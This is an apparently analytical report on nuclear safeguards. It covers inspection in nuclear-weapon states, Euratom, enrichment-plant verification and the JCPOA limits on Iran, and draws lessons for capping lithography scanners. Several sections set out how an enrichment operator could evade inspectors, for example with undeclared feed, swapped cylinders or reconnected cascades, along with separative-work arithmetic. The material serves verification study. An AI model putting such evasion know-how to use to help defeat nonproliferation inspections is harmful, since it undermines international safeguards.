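The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons. The five states it recognises as having them (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) have each signed a voluntary-offer agreement, which opens some civil facilities, chosen by the state, to the IAEA. The United States and China have therefore both already accepted international inspectors at some of their nuclear plants.

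France's agreement with the IAEA and Euratom took effect in 1981. The Commission sends the IAEA reports on civil material at the facilities the IAEA has designated, and IAEA inspectors visit particular civil installations. Euratom checks civil material across the country, so its coverage is much wider than the IAEA's.

Britain's agreement, the first of the five, came into force in 1978. It offered the IAEA all nuclear material in the country, "subject to exclusions for national security reasons only". The UK government's *Euratom Exit Factsheet* (2017) describes how Britain gave the IAEA a list of its civil facilities, from which the IAEA could pick any for inspection. Its choices included the separated plutonium at Sellafield and the uranium enrichment plant at Capenhurst. Britain could also remove a facility from the list, or withdraw material from the agreement, for national security reasons.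 According to the factsheet, withdrawals had come to involve only small quantities, for uses such as calibrating instruments and shielding against radiation.

The right to withdraw material affects what the IAEA can conclude about these countries. For 2024, it concluded that safeguarded material in selected facilities in the five states had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn from safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Withdrawal would defeat the purpose of inspection in a state that had pledged to make no weapons, but it is allowed in France and China because their agreements never required all the material to stay civil.

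### Britain under Euratom, and after

Britain shows how much inspection a nuclear-armed state may accept. More than 100 British facilities and other holders of nuclear material were under Euratom safeguards. In 2014, Euratom made about 220 inspections there, taking about 1,000 person-days. That is nearly twice the effort ABACC made in Argentina and Brazil combined in 2024. Inspectors were at sites like Sellafield in three weeks out of every four and visited enrichment plants monthly, but they visited some holders of small amounts only once every several years.

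The arrangement ended for reasons that had little to do with nuclear material. After the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the British government decided to leave Euratom as well. *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova 2019) cites the energy lawyer Silke Goldberg, who saw this as a political choice that reflected the government's reluctance to accept the jurisdiction of a non-British institution. On her account, Britain left partly because of the court that gives Euratom's inspectors their unusual strength.

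To replace Euratom's safeguards when it left, Britain needed a computer system to track nuclear material, more inspectors of its own, and new agreements with the IAEA and supplier countries. A draft withdrawal agreement of 2018 committed it to a system as effective and as broad in coverage as Euratom's. Euratom's safeguards in Britain stopped at the end of 2020, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) took over the main work of checking. The IAEA still inspects on a smaller scale. It has designated four facilities on two sites and made 31 inspections, according to ONR's *Safeguards annual report 2025*.

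Foreign governments now have less independent evidence that British civil material is well guarded, though it may be as well guarded as before. This hardly matters between friendly countries. But if China or the United States replaced international inspectors with its own regulator, the other would have little reason to trust the results.

### The same inspectors in Germany and France

The other 26 members of Euratom have no nuclear weapons and have pledged under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any. Since 1977 the IAEA has applied safeguards in these countries jointly with Euratom, under a single agreement that now covers them all. As in South America, the IAEA checks the regional inspectorate's findings and draws its own conclusions. The two bodies share the work to avoid duplication, under a principle they call "one job, one person".

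The same measurement by a Euratom inspector therefore supports different conclusions at a fuel plant in Germany and at one in France. In both plants, a full set of containers shows that the operator's accounts are correct. In Germany, it also helps to show that the country is keeping its pledge, because all nuclear material there is under safeguards and the permitted number of weapons is zero. In France, it shows only that this material is still in civil use.

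Material sent between Germany and France moves from one set of rules to the other, so the regulation treats the shipment much like an export outside the EU. An operator who plans to send more than one effective kilogram in either direction must notify the Commission at least eight working days before packing it. One effective kilogram is 1 kg of plutonium or 625 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent. Smaller consignments also require notice if together they exceed that amount within twelve months.

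No rule of this kind limits how much France may hold. France could double its civil stock and its arsenal, and Euratom could still correctly report no diversion. Euratom therefore verifies neither abstention nor a cap in France, and its founders never meant it to. It does show that a state with military secrets can accept outside inspectors in its civil plants for decades, even where civil and military work share a site. However, Euratom's members are close allies with a common court, and France did not have to accept any limit on its weapons when it accepted the inspectors.

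A lithography agreement that copied the defence exclusion would fail as a cap, because even accurate civil records would omit the scanners at military sites. The two governments could instead cap only civil scanners, but the right to withdraw scanners from civil use would then be a loophole. A state with 100 civil scanners could transfer 20 to a military site, buy 20 replacements and still report 100. A workable agreement could let a state move scanners to military sites, but they would still have to be counted.

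## Enrichment plants: detecting more production than was declared

Inspectors at uranium enrichment plants already check production against something close to a cap. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. A typical power reactor needs 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. A state under safeguards may make as much reactor-grade uranium as it likes, provided it declares all of it. Inspectors therefore have to establish whether a plant produced more than its operator declared. The declared amount works like a cap, except that no treaty fixes it and the operator can lawfully raise it.

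Most modern plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly lighter uranium-235 begins to separate from the rest. One centrifuge separates very little, so operators connect many in cascades. Uranium goes in as feed and comes out in two streams, the enriched product and the depleted tails. Steel cylinders attached to the pipes supply the feed and collect the product and tails. Garner and Whitaker's *A Monte Carlo Analysis of Weight Data* describes a hypothetical large plant that would empty 780 feed cylinders in a year and fill 720 with product and 649 with tails.

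### Three ways to misuse a plant

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019) sets out three kinds of misuse that inspectors try to detect. The simplest is removing declared product. Inspectors guard against this as they do at a fuel plant, by weighing cylinders, taking samples and drawing up a material balance. They aim to have every cylinder available for checking and to check at least 20 per cent of the flow, chosen at random.

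This is again harder at larger plants. *Analysis of the Effectiveness of Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) puts the uncertainty in one very large plant's yearly material balance at 158 kg of uranium-235. That is about twice the 75 kg that counts as a significant quantity in low-enriched uranium. At a plant one-twelfth the size, the uncertainty is 13 kg.

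An operator could also reconnect the cascades to make highly enriched uranium. This is the most dangerous misuse because it can be very fast. Goldston, Walker and Glaser, of Princeton University, estimated that a plant that converted one-eighth of its capacity to this purpose, starting with ten days' output of uranium enriched to 5 per cent, could make 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable material in a month.

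The remaining method is to bring in undeclared natural uranium, enrich it to the usual level and remove the extra product. Material accountancy cannot detect this, because it compares recorded inputs with recorded outputs and stocks. If 100 tonnes of unrecorded uranium enter the plant and the same 100 tonnes leave it, the material unaccounted for (MUF) does not change.

| Misuse | What inspectors look for | Main checks |
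|---|---|---|
| Removing declared product | Uranium missing from the accounts or from cylinders | Weighing, sampling and the yearly material balance |
| Making highly enriched uranium | Enrichment above the declared level, or altered pipework | Unannounced visits, instruments on pipes, environmental samples |
| Making extra low-enriched uranium from undeclared feed | Cylinders or flows that nobody declared | Operator declarations with random visits, continuous weighing, comparison with capacity |

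The IAEA also demands more certainty about highly enriched uranium than about low-enriched uranium. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) reports that the agency aims to detect undeclared production of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium with high confidence, but accepts a 50 per cent chance of detection for low-enriched uranium.

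### The Hexapartite approach

Centrifuge designs are valuable commercial secrets and would also help another country build a bomb, so the owners of the technology did not want inspectors to examine their machines. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, found that disputes, especially over access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard approach to inspection by more than a decade.

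The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ran from November 1980 to March 1983, settled the matter. The United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands took part, along with the IAEA and Euratom. In *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, Menzel describes their problem as how to make safeguards credible while protecting sensitive information and limiting the burden on operators.

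They agreed on different rules for the cascade halls and the rest of the plant. Outside the halls, inspectors would make 12 to 15 routine visits a year to check cylinders and accounts. Inside, they would have "limited-frequency unannounced access", under which the operator must admit them within two hours of a request. The project expected 4 to 12 such visits a year at a plant of typical size at the time. Two hours gives an operator time to cover sensitive equipment, but probably not to reconnect a cascade and remove the evidence.

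Inspectors usually follow a fixed route through the centrifuge halls. They look for new valves, pipes or places to draw off gas, and they can hold an instrument against a pipe to check whether the gas inside is highly enriched. They can do all this without seeing inside a centrifuge. A chip manufacturer might accept a similar arrangement, in which inspectors check what enters and leaves a scanner without learning how the factory uses it.

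Unannounced inspections have caught at least one undeclared change. On 21 January 2023, IAEA inspectors arrived without warning at Fordow, an Iranian plant, and found two cascades connected in a way that differed substantially from Iran's declaration, according to Rudaw's *UN nuclear watchdog warns on covert Iran centrifuge changes*. Iran then told the agency it had made the change five days earlier.

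However, the Hexapartite approach did not cover undeclared feed. Boyer, Gordon and Jo wrote in 2006 that the IAEA was visiting centrifuge plants as often as 17 to 21 times a year but could not detect extra low-enriched uranium. The agency had begun to address the problem in earnest only in April 2005, 22 years after the project ended. Inspectors had first developed ways to detect highly enriched uranium, any amount of which would be a violation at most plants. Only much later did they turn to excess production of low-enriched uranium, which plants were allowed to make in declared amounts.

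### Practice in Brazil and Argentina

Brazil has three enrichment facilities under ABACC's safeguards and Argentina has two. Boyer and colleagues noted in 2010 that inspection in Brazil did not follow the Hexapartite model. Between 1998 and 2007, ABACC approved separate approaches for Argentina's Pilcaniyeu plant, for two facilities at Aramar in Brazil and for the plant run by Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB).

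In December 2025 ABACC trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA in the procedures for Brazil's plants, with practical work at INB's site in Resende. Some of the instructors came from the Brazilian navy's technology centre, which is itself under inspection. It makes sense for operators to teach inspectors how the equipment works, but inspectors also need to practise looking for things an operator would prefer to hide.

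In 2024, inspectors made their first routine use of ABACC's method for sampling uranium hexafluoride, which captures the material on alumina pellets. It replaces the older method of collecting it as a gas. A laboratory can test the sample to check whether the uranium has the declared enrichment, which helps to detect false labels and highly enriched uranium. Inspectors cannot use the sample to determine how many other cylinders the plant filled.

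### What dust can reveal

Environmental sampling has the same limitation. Small amounts of uranium hexafluoride escape when workers connect and disconnect equipment, leaving microscopic particles on nearby surfaces. Inspectors have sampled these particles since 1996, and laboratories can measure the enrichment of individual ones.

If an operator has declared that a plant never enriches uranium above 5 per cent, a particle enriched to 60 per cent would be strong evidence of misuse, unless it came in on contaminated equipment. Inspectors would not have to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the plant made, because the permitted amount is zero.

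Iran was openly enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow, so highly enriched particles were no surprise there. But samples taken on 22 January 2023 contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7 per cent. Dawn reported Iran's explanation that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred. According to Reuters' *IAEA report says pressing Iran on enrichment to near bomb-grade* (2023), the IAEA was still discussing the particles' origin with Iran at the end of February. The particles showed that some uranium had been enriched above the declared level, but not how much uranium or whether it was intentional.

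Extra low-enriched uranium leaves no such clue. If a plant declares 100 cylinders at 5 per cent and secretly fills ten more, particles from all 110 have the same enrichment. Taking more samples does not help, because the amount of dust depends on leaks and cleaning as well as production. Undeclared chips from a lawful factory would pose the same difficulty if they had the same design as the declared ones.

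### What 1 per cent of a plant could make

Whether this gap matters depends on how much an operator could make with a small share of a plant. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The unit is a kilogram, although it measures how much sorting the centrifuges do and not how much uranium passes through them. The formula is:

separative work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

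P, T and F are the masses of uranium in the product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of each that are uranium-235. V is a function that gives a value to each level of enrichment, with ln meaning the natural logarithm:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

No uranium disappears in the process, so the mass of the product determines the masses of the feed and tails: F = P × (p − t) ÷ (f − t), and T = F − P.

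Take a plant with a capacity of 6,000 tonnes of separative work a year, one of the sizes that Boyer and colleagues studied in 2010. Assume, as they did, that the feed is natural uranium at 0.711 per cent, the product is 5 per cent and the tails are 0.34 per cent. Each kilogram of product then needs 12.56 kg of feed and leaves 11.56 kg of tails. The work per kilogram is:

1 × 2.650 + 11.56 × 5.642 − 12.56 × 4.869 ≈ 6.72 SWU

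One per cent of the plant's annual capacity is 60 tonnes, or 60,000 SWU. At 6.72 SWU per kilogram, that is enough to produce about 8,930 kg of low-enriched uranium a year. This would contain about 446 kg of uranium-235, or about six significant quantities of 75 kg each.

The operator would need about 112 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium. At the cylinder sizes in the 2010 study, this means roughly 14 extra cylinders of feed, 6 of product and 13 of tails, alongside about 3,300 declared ones.

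Undeclared low-enriched uranium could not be used directly in a bomb, but it would make a secret enrichment plant much easier to build, because the plant would need far fewer centrifuges. By the same formula, enriching uranium from 5 to 90 per cent takes only about a fifth of the work needed to reach 90 per cent from natural uranium (if the secret plant leaves tails of 1 per cent).

### Declarations and random visits

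Since the extra uranium looks lawful, inspectors have to compare the plant's activity with what the operator declared. Boyer, Gordon and Jo proposed a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer in which the operator records each cylinder's number, weight, enrichment and position, and the times workers connect and disconnect it. The operator cannot change an entry later. Inspectors arrive at random times, read the latest entries and check whether they match the cylinders attached to the pipes. Cameras watch the stations where cylinders are attached, in case someone removes one after the visit is announced but before the inspectors arrive.

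The operator also agrees to keep cylinders on site for a set time so that inspectors can check them. This holding time can be shorter if inspectors visit more often. In the 2006 proposal, it was 32 days with 6 visits a year and 14 days with 14 visits a year.

The chance of catching undeclared production depends on how long the extra cylinders remain attached. If they are there for T days, and the operator could cheat on any of T₀ days in the year, the chance that at least one of r random visits coincides with them is:

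1 − (1 − T ÷ T₀)^r

Boyer, Gordon and Jo imagined a plant of 1,000 tonnes whose operator had understated its capacity by 20 per cent. The operator would need 19 days to make one significant quantity with the hidden capacity. They left out the 14 days of the annual stocktake, when nobody would risk cheating, so T₀ is 351 days. They found that inspectors would need 13 random visits for a 50 per cent chance of detection.

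The same 13 visits give very different results at the 6,000-tonne plant:

| Plant capacity | Share used secretly | Days to make one significant quantity | Chance that 13 visits detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes | 20% | 19 | 51% |
| 6,000 tonnes | 20% | 3 | 11% |
| 6,000 tonnes | 1% | 61 | 92% |

An operator who uses a fifth of the large plant for three days would probably escape detection, and inspectors would need about 80 visits a year for an even chance of catching the operator. Using 1 per cent of the plant looks much riskier, because the extra cylinders stay attached for two months. But the 92 per cent figure holds only if inspectors recognise an undeclared cylinder when they see one. Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues (2021), in *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis*, point out that the cylinders have lacked unique identifiers, so inspectors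 can confirm only that the right number are attached. An operator might go undetected by replacing a declared cylinder with an undeclared one.

### Comparing output with capacity

At some plants, inspectors also calculate how much separative work the declared production required and compare it with the plant's design capacity. If the 6,000-tonne plant declares production that needed only 5,940 tonnes of separative work, the other 60 might have been used to enrich undeclared uranium, or might equally have gone unused because centrifuges broke down or customers ordered less.

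The calculation is also sensitive to small errors. If the tails were 0.33 per cent instead of 0.34, each kilogram of product would need about 1.7 per cent more work, which is more than the 1 per cent that inspectors are looking for. Boyer and colleagues (2010) give the random error for tails as 20 per cent of the measured value with portable instruments and 0.5 per cent with laboratory analysis. The comparison therefore needs laboratory samples, and even then it depends on knowing the plant's true capacity. It detects large excesses better than small ones.

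### Weighing every cylinder continuously

Load cells, electronic weighing sensors built into the stations where cylinders are attached, let inspectors follow the flow between visits. A feed cylinder gets lighter as it empties, while the product and tails cylinders get heavier. Over time, these changes should balance and match the operator's declarations.

The Georges Besse II plant in France has used this method under IAEA safeguards since November 2020. Inspectors receive weights from every feed and withdrawal station every ten minutes, along with enrichment measurements and readings from the plant's more accurate scales. Software checks that the flows of total uranium and uranium-235 each balance. Vial and colleagues report that the IAEA was able to cut its inspection days by 60 per cent, although Euratom kept its effort unchanged. The operator no longer has to hold cylinders until the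 next inspection.

The ten-minute interval was a compromise, because more frequent data might reveal how the centrifuges perform. Garner and Whitaker simulated how far apart the readings could be before inspectors lost track of a significant quantity. In their simulated 4,000-tonne plant, readings every three hours led to an error of about 37 kg of uranium-235 over a year, or half a significant quantity. The error was 83 kg with readings every four hours. With daily readings it was more than 3,500 kg, because inspectors would often miss a cylinder's true full or empty weight. These results assume that the hoses add nothing to the reading, and the errors grow sharply if they add even 7 kg.

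The data come from the operator's own equipment, so inspectors have to confirm they are genuine. During unannounced visits, inspectors check which stations are occupied and take samples to compare with the recorded measurements. They still search the cascade halls, because the weights at the monitored stations would balance even if someone fed in uranium and drew off all the product and tails through hidden pipes.

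Vial and colleagues, who include IAEA staff, write that ruling out undeclared production at large plants with the older methods is "always a challenge", because inspectors cannot keep track of what is in each cylinder throughout the process. They say load cells have "dramatically enhanced" the chance of detection, but they give no percentage. The French plant they describe is also an easy place to start, since France already has nuclear weapons and little reason to make low-enriched uranium in secret.

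Staged attempts at cheating could provide a figure. World Nuclear News' *IAEA Centre of Excellence launched at Capenhurst* describes how Urenco, a European enrichment company, is turning a decommissioned centrifuge plant in Britain into a centre for testing verification technology and training inspectors. One team could try to run undeclared uranium through the equipment there while another tried to detect it.

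## Iran from 2016: inspectors verify numerical limits

In July 2015, Iran agreed to limit its centrifuges, enriched uranium and heavy water in return for sanctions relief. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The agreement, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), took effect on 16 January 2016, and the UN Security Council asked the IAEA to verify it. At other enrichment plants, inspectors compare production with the operator's declarations. In Iran they also compared it with fixed limits, which makes this the clearest case of the IAEA checking caps.

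### The limits

The limits are in *Annex I*, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The main ones were:

| What Iran limited | Limit | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other chemical forms | Inspectors' verification of Iran's accounts |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent | Online monitors |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz | 5,060 of the IR-1 model | Access as often as daily, and monitoring of machines in storage |
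| Stock of heavy water | 130 tonnes, falling to 90 once a redesigned reactor at Arak was running | Iran's reports on stock and production, and IAEA visits |

Uranium hexafluoride is about 68 per cent uranium by weight, so the permitted 300 kg contained roughly 202 kg of uranium. At 3.67 per cent enrichment, about 7.4 kg of that was uranium-235. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so Iran could not have made one from the permitted stock alone. The Arms Control Association (2022), a US advocacy group, estimates the breakout time under the full set of limits at 12 months.

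Nothing capped how much uranium Iran could enrich in a year, which made the stock limit awkward to keep. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, estimated that 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges could produce roughly 1,400 to 2,000 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride a year. At that rate, Iran would use up its 300 kg allowance in eight to eleven weeks. As the Institute for Science and International Security's *Reconciling the 300 kg Cap with Iran's Monthly Production of LEU* points out, Iran would then have to send the surplus abroad or dilute it back to natural uranium for as long as the centrifuges kept running. Continued operation, which breaks no rule under ordinary safeguards, would eventually breach the stock cap unless Iran removed the surplus.

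For the first ten years, Iran was allowed to produce enriched uranium only with the IR-1, an early centrifuge model, so counting centrifuges also gave a fair measure of capacity. Newer models are several times as powerful, so from year 11 the parties planned to convert different models into separative work units (SWU), based on the work each performed in a cascade. The EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution* (2016) set out how to measure that work. Year 11 began in January 2026, long after Iran had abandoned the limits.

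### Counting centrifuges and their parts

The online monitors, mounted on the pipes of the enrichment plant, counted gamma rays from uranium-235 and measured the pressure of the gas, which together show how enriched it is. Inspectors had previously depended on samples, but now had continuous readings. Iran was not allowed to enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent, so one reliable reading above that level would be enough to show a violation.

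Inspectors had to count centrifuges to verify the limit on them. According to Rauf's *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*, Iran had to cut its operating IR-1 machines from nearly 20,000 to about 6,100. About 1,000 of these stayed at Fordow, where Iran could not enrich uranium. The surplus went into a hall at Natanz under continuous monitoring, with seals that reported their status electronically to inspectors on site. Iran could use the stored machines as spares. The IAEA confirmed each centrifuge failure before anyone removed the machine, and Iran could then take one replacement out of storage. If the stock of spares fell to 500, Iran could build more to keep it there, but only as fast as machines had been failing.

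Under a simple cap, a hidden machine is a breach only if it takes the total over the limit. The JCPOA avoided this problem by limiting where Iran could install centrifuges as well as how many it could run. For 15 years, Iran could install them only at named locations. If an inspector had found one installed in an unlisted building, that would have been a breach even if Iran was running only 4,000 at Natanz, below the cap.

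Iran could still have secretly built centrifuges for a site unknown to inspectors. The IAEA therefore monitored the manufacture of rotor tubes (the thin cylinders that spin) and bellows (the flexible joints that connect sections of tube). Iran supplied an initial inventory of both and reported every change. Inspectors could count and number each part, including those inside finished centrifuges.

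Iran also declared the equipment that made the parts, such as flow-forming machines for metal tubes and filament-winding machines for carbon-fibre ones. The IAEA could keep this equipment under continuous surveillance. The arrangement was to last 20 years, twice as long as the limit of 5,060 centrifuges. With a complete record, inspectors could work out how many rotors should exist:

initial inventory + rotors made − rotors destroyed = rotors that should exist

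This is the material balance of a fuel plant, applied to whole items and so free of measurement error.

Monitoring also covered the raw material. For 25 years, the IAEA could check that all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate went to a declared conversion plant. A secret enrichment plant would then have needed a secret source of uranium as well as secret centrifuges.

If the IAEA suspected undeclared work elsewhere, it could ask Iran for an explanation and then for access. If the two sides had not settled the matter within 14 days, it went to the Joint Commission, a committee of the eight parties. The commission had seven days to advise on a solution, either by consensus or by at least five votes, which the United States, its three European allies and the EU held between them. Iran then had three days to comply. The full 24 days would be long enough to empty a building. Environmental sampling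 would probably still find traces of uranium, but it would not reveal that a workshop had handled only new centrifuge rotors.

Rauf reports that the IAEA estimated the cost of all this, including Iran's Additional Protocol, at €9.2 million a year.

### A tonne too much heavy water

Heavy water is water made with a heavier form of hydrogen. It is useful in reactors that produce substantial amounts of plutonium (Associated Press, *UN report notes minor Iranian violation of nuclear deal*, 2016).

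On 17 February 2016, a month after the deal took effect, Iran's stock of heavy water reached 130.9 tonnes, 0.7 per cent over the 130-tonne limit. Iran shipped out 20 tonnes a week later. World Nuclear News' *IAEA issues first Iran verification report* says the IAEA had verified and sealed this shipment, which brought the stock back below the limit.

In November the stock reached 130.1 tonnes, this time only 100 kg over the limit, or less than 0.1 per cent. Iran first planned to export 5 tonnes but sent 11, and IAEA inspectors checked the amount again at its destination abroad, as the IAEA (2016) reported that December. If the measurement of the stock had an error of 0.2 per cent, like the scales in the invented fuel plant, the 100 kg excess would be well within it. A less co-operative state could have disputed the measurement instead of exporting the surplus.

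It is unclear whether Iran had broken the agreement. Annex I estimates Iran's needs at 130 tonnes of heavy water and requires Iran to make any excess available for export, but it sets no explicit cap on Iran's stock and no deadline for finding a buyer. *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit* (Murphy, Reuters, 2016) called the figure a "soft limit", while the Associated Press called the same overrun a minor violation. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told the agency's board that Iran should avoid such situations in future "to maintain international confidence" (quoted in JURIST, *IAEA: Iran repeatedly failing to keep nuclear commitments*, 2016).

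The US government was relaxed about the excess, and a State Department spokesman said that Iran had made no effort to hide it. Earlier in the year, the United States had bought 32 tonnes of Iranian heavy water for $8.6 million to help Iran stay under the limit.

Albright and Stricker (2016) were more critical. *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* reported, partly from unnamed officials, that the Joint Commission had let Iran store heavy water in Oman without a buyer and under Iranian control. It also found that Iran's plant was producing more than 25 tonnes a year instead of the expected 16, fast enough to make an excess of 0.9 tonnes in about two weeks. The complaint about Oman has some merit, because the heavy water still belonged to Iran, even though Iran would have needed longer to use it than heavy water kept at home. A cap that lets a country remedy an excess by exporting it should therefore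 specify whether the country has to give up control.

No such remedy exists under a ban. If a state that had pledged to hold no nuclear weapons were found with one, sending it abroad would not undo the breach.

### Uranium that stopped counting

The 300 kg limit led to a different dispute, over which uranium counted toward it. When the parties concluded the deal, Iran had more than 100 kg of waste containing low-enriched uranium, according to RFE/RL's *Iran, World Powers Release Restricted Nuclear Documents* (2016). The Joint Commission declared some of this uranium "unrecoverable" and left it out of the total. The IAEA certified in January 2016 that Iran was within the limit. A senior official told Albright and Stricker that Iran would have exceeded it without the exemption.

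The commission made these decisions in private, and the parties published them only in December 2016, after suspicions had spread that Iran was cheating. People who have not read a confidential exemption can mistake its use for a concealed violation.

More uranium was stuck inside a plant that had once converted uranium hexafluoride into oxide powder. Albright and Stricker put the amount left in its pipes and tanks at 100 to 200 kg, a large part of Iran's whole allowance. At first it counted towards the limit. In January 2017, the Joint Commission (2017) adopted a test for excluding it:

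1. Iran feeds depleted uranium through the equipment to flush it out.
2. The flushing continues until the material coming out is no more enriched than natural uranium, and the IAEA verifies this.
3. Iran dilutes any enriched uranium that the flushing has brought out.
4. Whatever is still stuck in the equipment no longer counts, provided that Iran does not build or operate a plant capable of recovering it for 15 years.

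None of this uranium counted toward Iran's limit during the flushing, for up to 120 days. Iran had come close to that limit before the process began. By late February its official stock had fallen by half, Reuters (2017) reported, mainly because the parties had reclassified uranium that Iran still held.

The argument for the exclusion is that the limit was meant to slow a breakout, and uranium stuck inside old pipes would be slow to use. Albright and Stricker had argued some months earlier that recovering such uranium is usually chemically straightforward, and that a government racing to build a bomb would go to trouble that a commercial operator would not. The ban on recovery plants partly answers them, since inspectors could prove a breach by finding such a plant, without weighing any uranium. But the ban offers little protection once a government has decided to break out and no longer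 cares about the agreement.

Both disputes were about a counting rule, which defines what counts towards a limit and by how much. The JCPOA contained some counting rules. For example, it exempted Russian-made fuel for Russian-supplied reactors in Iran, and it exempted Iranian-made fuel only if experts agreed that nobody could readily turn it back into uranium hexafluoride. The negotiators had not provided for uranium stuck in pipes. A lithography agreement would probably run into similar cases, such as a scanner with no lens.

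### Over the limits in the open

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran at first stayed within the heavy-water limit, holding 124.8 tonnes in February 2019, according to the IAEA (2019). From May 2019 it dropped its commitments one at a time.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | The uranium stock passes 300 kg, and Iran begins enriching to 4.5 per cent |
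| September 2019 | Iran abandons the limits on advanced centrifuges |
| November 2019 | Iran resumes enrichment at Fordow, and its heavy water passes 130 tonnes |
| January 2021 | Iran begins enriching to 20 per cent |
| April 2021 | Iran begins enriching to 60 per cent |

According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's stock of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 5 per cent contained about 2,182 kg of uranium in November 2021, roughly eleven times the cap.

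Iran generally announced what it was doing, and the IAEA confirmed it. On 16 November 2019, for example, Iran told the agency that its stock of heavy water had exceeded 130 tonnes. The IAEA (2019) reported that inspectors measured 131.5 tonnes the next day. The inspectors could evidently check a declared stock against a limit quickly and to within a fraction of a tonne. But Iran was exceeding the limits openly, to put pressure on the other parties, so these years are weak evidence of whether the IAEA would have caught a secret excess.

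### Why nobody can restore the centrifuge record

On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring under the JCPOA. As a stopgap, Iran was to keep recording data for the IAEA and hand it over if the parties restored the deal, but they never did. In June 2022, Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed for the JCPOA.

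The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that the agency has lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, and that it will not be possible to restore it. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose inspectors knew of 1,000 rotors when the cameras stopped. Years later, Iran shows them 2,400 and says that it has made 1,500 and scrapped 100:

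1,000 + 1,500 − 100 = 2,400

The figures agree, but they would also agree if Iran had made 2,500 rotors, hidden 1,000 and left those out of its reported production. Inspectors can count every rotor they are shown, but they no longer have an independent figure for how many Iran made. Factory records and carbon fibre purchases might narrow the range of estimates, though most of that evidence would come from Iran.

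Ordinary safeguards, which follow nuclear material, continued in the meantime. Inspectors were still visiting Iran's declared enrichment plants in June 2025 and knew that these contained more than 20,000 centrifuges. But ordinary safeguards did not cover centrifuge manufacturing, because a rotor contains no uranium when it leaves the workshop. The IAEA had been unable to check manufacturing since February 2021, so it did not know how many centrifuges Iran had built. A lithography cap would limit machines, so it could face the same problem. If inspectors lost access to a scanner factory for a year, they might never be able to establish how many scanners it had made.

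### From 2025 to late 2026

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. It estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began, about 49 times the old cap. That included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors have not seen it since, although the IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. The agency has now lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium as well as the centrifuges.

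Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, or on its centrifuge inventory.

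By then the IAEA was no longer comparing Iran's programme with the 2015 limits. Its report refers to older Security Council resolutions, which require Iran to suspend all enrichment. A suspension ought to be easier to verify than a cap, since any enrichment would be a breach. But the IAEA could not confirm a suspension either, because its inspectors could not get in.

Little had changed by late 2026. The agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the bombing started, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In the latest quarter, inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station, which was undamaged. At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let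 inspections resume*, 2026).

Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the United States threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. It has also complained to the IAEA about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and stressed that the agency's work must stay confidential, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has obvious reasons to keep inspectors out, but its concern has some basis, because an inventory that locates every important machine would also help anyone planning an attack. The United States and China would both consider that risk before handing one over.

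### One capped state

Only Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. The six countries on the other side, five of which had nuclear weapons, did not agree to reduce anything or admit Iranian inspectors. When the United States withdrew, Iran could not accuse it of exceeding a stockpile limit, so Iran responded by exceeding its own limits. In a US–China agreement, both sides would be capped, and each could threaten to match the other's excess. This might discourage small violations, or it might lead both sides to exceed their caps after one does.

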